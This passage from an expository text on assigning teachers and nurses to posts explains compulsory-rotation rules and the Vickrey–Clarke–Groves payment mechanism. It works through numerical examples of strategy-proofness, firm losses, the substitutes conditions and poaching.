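Compulsory exchange also gives divisions less reason to train their staff, because another division will get the benefit. Kitahara and Uno therefore want a rule that respects improvement: if a division's worker becomes more attractive to the others, the division must not get a worse replacement. Their chain serial dictatorship does this:

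1. Divide the divisions into groups, and let each group choose only from a set of workers who come from other groups. This is possible as long as no group contains more than half of the divisions.
2. The division with the highest priority chooses first.
3. The division that has just lost its worker chooses next. If it has already chosen, the turn passes to the remaining division with the highest priority.

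Suppose wards 1 and 2 form one group and wards 3 and 4 the other. Ward 1 chooses the nurse from ward 3, so ward 3 chooses next and takes the nurse from ward 2. Ward 2 then gets the nurse from ward 4, and ward 4 gets the nurse from ward 1. Ward 3 chose before ward 4 because ward 1 preferred its nurse to ward 4's. No ward can gain by misreporting its preferences, because its own list doesn't affect when its turn comes.

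A drawback of the grouping is that wards 1 and 2 cannot swap nurses even if both would like to. Kitahara and Uno prove that without groups, no rule for three divisions can both respect improvement and be efficient among complete exchanges. (Their printed proof covers only one of two possible outcomes, but the result is correct.) The three divisions can pass their workers round in only two directions. The exchange is clockwise if division 1 gets the worker from 2, 2 gets the worker from 3, and 3 gets the worker from 1.

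1. If all three prefer clockwise, an efficient rule must choose it. Suppose division 2 then comes to prefer the worker from 1 and now wants to go anticlockwise. Division 1 still prefers clockwise and its worker has improved, so the direction must not change.
2. If all three prefer anticlockwise, the rule must choose that. Suppose division 3 then comes to prefer the worker from 1. Division 1 still prefers anticlockwise, so the direction must not change.
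3. Suppose division 1 next comes to prefer the worker from 2. Division 2 still prefers anticlockwise, so again the direction must not change.
4. Divisions 1 and 3 now prefer clockwise and division 2 prefers anticlockwise, exactly as at the end of the first step. The rule would have to choose both directions at once.

With four divisions, no rule can have both of these properties and also be strategy-proof.

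Rotation can also harm the organisation. Kitahara and Uno cite research showing that compulsory rotation of loan officers in Indian banks temporarily reduced efficiency, and that frequent moves can deprive customs services of expertise. They also suggest that rotation could be acceptable over a whole career, if each person spends a few years in a poor post and later gets a good one. Their model covers a single round, so it cannot test this idea. It also does not protect a worker with a sick parent or a child at school, whose division must send her away even if she and the division both want her to stay.

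Complete exchange can share unpopular posts among more people, but like voluntary exchange it leaves every shortage as it was.

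## Paying people to take posts

When people may refuse to move, none of the rules described so far can fill a post that nobody wants, but extra pay can. Haryana already pays regular teachers an extra 10% to work in Nuh. *Teacher Compensation and Structural Inequality* (Bobba, Ederer and colleagues, 2026) found that higher salaries in less desirable parts of Peru attracted qualified teachers and improved pupils' learning.

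An authority that sets a fixed bonus has to guess what teachers would accept. If it guesses too low, the post stays empty, and if it guesses too high, it overpays. It could ask teachers instead, but a teacher who expects her answer to determine her pay has a reason to exaggerate how much she needs.

### Values and costs

Bikhchandani and Mishra (2026), in *Strategy-proof and Efficient Job Matching with Participation Constraints*, study how to get workers to report their costs honestly. A worker's cost at a firm is the lowest salary she would accept there, and only she knows it. In their model, each firm can hire several workers and each worker can have one job. Everyone knows what each group of workers is worth to each firm, and an extra worker never lowers a group's value. A worker's gain is her salary minus her cost, and a firm's gain is the value of its workers minus their salaries.

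An assignment is efficient in this model if it maximises the total surplus, which is the value all the firms get from their workers minus the workers' costs. Salaries don't affect the total, because they only move money from firms to workers.

Devi and Esha, who both preferred post a to post b, show how this works. Suppose that filling either post is worth 10 to its school, and that their costs are:

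| | Cost at a | Cost at b |
|---|---|---|
| Devi | 1 | 6 |
| Esha | 2 | 4 |

Sending Devi to a and Esha to b gives a surplus of 20 − 1 − 4 = 15, while swapping them gives only 12. Without money, if the rule always fills both posts, Esha could get post a by claiming she would accept nothing else. The right salaries remove her incentive to make that claim.

### The VCG payment

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, chooses the assignment with the highest surplus according to the reported costs. It then pays each hired worker w

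p(w) = V(W) − V(W∖w) + c(w).

Here V(W) is the highest possible surplus with all the workers, V(W∖w) is the highest possible surplus without w, and c(w) is the cost w reported for the job she gets. She therefore receives this cost plus whatever she adds to the surplus. Workers without a job get nothing.

Without Devi, the best plan would send Esha to a, for a surplus of 8. Without Esha, it would send Devi to a, for a surplus of 9. Devi's salary is therefore 15 − 8 + 1 = 8, and Esha's is 15 − 9 + 4 = 10. After costs, Devi gains 7 and Esha gains 6.

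If Esha now claims that she could not bear post b, she gets post a, but her salary falls to 12 − 9 + 2 = 5. She gains only 3, half of what she would gain by telling the truth.

The same reasoning protects every worker:

1. The formula pays a worker the surplus that everyone else gets from the chosen assignment, leaving out her own cost and salary, minus V(W∖w).
2. After subtracting her true cost, her gain is the total surplus of that assignment, calculated with her true costs, minus V(W∖w).
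3. Her report cannot change V(W∖w), because the office calculates it without her.
4. So she wants the office to choose the assignment with the highest surplus at her true costs, and it does so if she reports them.

The rule is also individually rational for workers. A truthful worker gains V(W) − V(W∖w), which is never negative because the office could have left her out.

### Why no other salaries work

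Suppose one firm values one worker at 10. An efficient rule hires her whenever her cost is below 10. Her salary must be the same for every cost she could report below 10, or she would report whichever one paid the most. If the salary were 8 and her cost were 9, she would claim a cost of 11 to avoid being hired. If the salary were 12 and her cost were 11, she would claim a cost of 9 to get the job. Only a salary of 10 avoids both problems.

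This also determines Esha's salaries. She should work at b rather than nowhere whenever her cost there is below 10, so post b must pay her 10. She should work at b rather than a whenever her cost at b is less than 5 above her cost at a, so post a must pay her 5 less than b. These are the salaries VCG offered her.

*Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmstrom, 1979) proves that if the set of possible costs is convex (any weighted average of two possible lists of costs is also possible), every efficient and strategy-proof rule pays each worker the surplus of everyone else plus an amount that doesn't depend on her report. Bikhchandani and Mishra assume that unemployed workers get no salary, which fixes that amount. VCG is then the only efficient and strategy-proof rule, and it is individually rational for workers without any further assumption.

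Uniqueness can fail if there are gaps between the possible costs. If a firm values a worker at 10 and knows that her cost is either 1 or 20, any salary from 1 to 20 will attract her if her cost is 1 and give her no reason to lie if it is 20.

### How a firm can lose

Under VCG, a firm can pay more for work than it is worth. Suppose that two workers are worth 10 together but nothing separately, and that each has a cost of 1. The surplus is 8 with both and zero if either is missing, so VCG pays each of them 8 − 0 + 1 = 9, and the firm pays 18 in total for work worth 10.

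The loss depends on how the firm values a single worker:

| Value of one worker | Value of both | Surplus with both | Surplus without one | Salary of each | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9 | −8 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

In the first row, the whole surplus disappears if either worker leaves, so the formula credits each of them with the full amount. In the second row, each worker adds 5 whether or not the other is there, and the firm pays exactly 10. In the third row, the second worker adds less than the first, and the firm keeps some of the surplus.

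The firm in the first row cannot solve the problem by offering lower salaries. If one worker has a cost of 1, it is efficient to hire the other at any cost below 9, so her salary has to be 9. At a salary of 5, a worker with a cost of 6 would refuse, even though hiring both would have produced a surplus of 3.

Computer scientists know this problem from hiring teams. Suppose a hospital can cover a ward with either one agency doctor who charges 10 or five nurses who cost 1 each. If the other four nurses ask for 1, a nurse could ask for up to 6 before the doctor became cheaper, so VCG pays each nurse 6, or 30 in total. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009) studies truthful rules that overpay less. Holmstrom's theorem implies that such a rule must sometimes hire a team that isn't the cheapest.

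### Weak substitutes

Bikhchandani and Mishra prove that VCG is individually rational for firms at every possible set of costs exactly when each firm's values satisfy a condition called weak substitutes. Let u(S) be the value of a group of workers S to the firm. The condition is that, for every group S,

u(S) ≥ the sum, over all workers w in S, of [u(S) − u(S∖w)].

Each term in the sum is a worker's marginal value, the amount by which the group's value would fall if she alone left. In the table, the marginal values add up to 20, 10 and 6 for the three firms, and the pair is worth 10 at each, so only the first firm violates the condition. Bikhchandani and Mishra compare the condition to the argument for a union, which is that workers can each claim only their marginal value if they bargain one at a time, but can claim the value of the whole group if they bargain together.

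To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose a worker disappears. If the office left everyone else in place, the surplus would fall by her marginal value minus her cost. Rearranging people might reduce that loss, so her contribution to the surplus is at most that much. Her salary is her cost plus this contribution, so it is at most her marginal value. Under weak substitutes, the marginal values of a firm's workers add up to no more than the workers are worth together, so the firm's salaries also add up to no more than that.

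The condition is also necessary. Suppose some group violates it, its members have no cost at this firm and prohibitive costs elsewhere, and everyone else has a prohibitive cost at this firm. The office hires the group and has no replacement for any member, so each salary equals the worker's full marginal value and the firm makes a loss.

Whether schools satisfy the condition depends on how the authority values a filled vacancy. If it uses a convex penalty, such as the square of the shortage, each additional teacher at a school is worth no more than the one before, which always satisfies weak substitutes. But an inspector who counts only schools that meet their target gives no credit for the first teacher at a school that lacks two, and full credit for the second. That school corresponds to the loss-making firm in the first row of the table. A school that needs both a physics and a mathematics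 teacher before it can open a science stream has the same problem.

### Dismissals and poaching

Even a firm that makes no loss may want to dismiss some of the workers it receives. Suppose a ward values one nurse at 2, two nurses at 2, and three at 3, and that the nurses have no costs. These values satisfy weak substitutes. VCG sends all three nurses to the ward and pays each 1, so the ward breaks even. If it dismissed two, it would keep one nurse worth 2 for a salary of 1.

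A rule is strongly individually rational if no worker or firm would rather withdraw completely and no firm can gain by dismissing some of its staff while paying the rest the same salaries. Bikhchandani and Mishra prove that VCG has this property exactly when every firm's values are submodular, meaning that a worker never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group inside it. The ward's values are not submodular because the third nurse adds 1 while the second adds nothing. When values are submodular, a firm that dismisses several people loses at least the sum of their marginal values and saves no more than that sum in salaries.

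Firms might also poach each other's workers. Suppose school P values Tanvi and Usha at 10 each and Vidya at 20, but the total value it can get from its teachers is capped at 20. School Q values each of them at 10. Working at Q would cost Tanvi and Usha 8 each, and all other costs are zero. VCG assigns Tanvi and Usha to P at salaries of 8 each, and Vidya to Q at a salary of 10. P's values are submodular, so it has no reason to dismiss anyone, and it gains 4. But it could gain 9 by replacing both teachers with Vidya and paying her 11.

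Ruling out poaching at every possible set of costs requires firms' values to have a stronger property, called gross substitutes. If a firm with this property wants a worker at her current salary, it still wants her at that salary when other workers become more expensive. P lacks the property because if Tanvi's salary rises, P may replace Usha too. Bando, Imamura and Kazumura, in *Strategy-proofness and competitive equilibrium with transferable utility*, prove that if even one firm lacks the property, no strategy-proof rule can always find salaries at which every firm and worker would choose the assignment they get. Their theorem allows for a wide range of costs, and poaching need not be possible at all of them. If working at Q cost Tanvi and Usha less than 5 each, VCG would send them there and Vidya to P, and nobody could gain by poaching.

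*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* notes that gross substitutes is a stronger condition than submodularity. Bikhchandani and Mishra consider gross substitutes too strong an assumption for most firms, but a school district may not need it, because the district can forbid poaching. In Los Angeles, for example, teachers need their principal's approval to start a transfer within the district.

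### Using salaries for reassignment

In a reassignment, people already have posts, so we can measure each cost relative to staying. If a teacher prefers the new post, her cost is negative. A surplus school's limit on releases doesn't affect the truthfulness argument as long as the office considers only assignments that respect it. The limit also doesn't affect the proof that weak substitutes protect the receiving schools, because keeping one more teacher at her old school never breaks it.

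But the rule can then charge people for good posts. Suppose school s2 can release only one of t2 and t3, and school d2 values either of them at 10. Moving to d2 is worth 5 to t2 and 3 to t3. VCG moves t2 and cuts her pay by 3, which is what t3 loses by staying. An authority that must pay similar teachers equally, as India's school rules require, could not do this, nor could it pay Devi and Esha different salaries if they had the same qualifications and experience.

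If the authority can pay people to take posts, a rule can be both efficient and strategy-proof when people care which acceptable post they get. If the authority also values each filled post highly enough, the rule fills as many posts as possible. No strategy-proof rule can guarantee this for such people without payments.

The payments also encourage useful preparation. *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns* (Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers, 2015) shows that an efficient rule leads people to invest efficiently beforehand if and only if it is strategy-proof. If Esha buys a motorbike that cuts her cost at b from 4 to 2, her salary stays at 10 and she keeps the whole saving. She will therefore buy it whenever it costs less than 2, which is when the purchase raises the total surplus.

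Groups can still gain by misreporting together. When two workers are worth 10 only as a pair, each one's salary is 10 minus the other's reported cost. If both have a cost of 1 but report zero, both salaries rise from 9 to 10. By contrast, under the transfer mechanism with trichotomous preferences, no group can misreport in a way that helps all its members. *Eliciting Preferences to Assign Positions and Compensation* shows that when people can also bribe each other to misreport, essentially the only rules that can't be manipulated are those that ignore the reports.

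Schools may also misreport if only they know what a teacher is worth to them. Suppose a school values a teacher at 10 and her cost is 4. To keep her honest, VCG pays her 10, the highest cost at which she would still be hired. To keep the school honest, it charges the school 4, the lowest value at which the school would still get her. Somebody else has to pay the missing 6. *Two-sided allocation problems, decomposability, and the impossibility of efficient trade* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which private information on both sides also prevents efficient trade in much larger markets.

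### Surplus and shortages

VCG maximises total surplus, which can leave shortages less even than the Lorenz dominant transfer would. Suppose a remote school lacks four teachers and a town school lacks two. Two teachers would move to the town school at no cost to themselves, or to the remote school at a cost of 5 each. The result depends on how the authority values the vacancies they fill:

| Value of filling vacancies | Shortages left at the remote and town schools | Total salaries |
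|---|---|---|
| 10 for each vacancy | 4, 0 | 20 |
| Fall in the sum of squared shortages | 3, 1 | 9 |
| Three times that fall | 2, 2 | 30 |

If the two teachers accept both schools, the Lorenz dominant transfer leaves shortages of 2 and 2. An authority that values every filled vacancy equally sends both teachers to town, because they prefer it. If it squares the shortages, it gives the remote school's vacancies more weight, but only enough to send one teacher there. If it triples the weight on shortages, it sends both, although a higher cost of working at the remote school could reverse that result. The authority then pays 30 in salaries to two people whose costs add up to 10.
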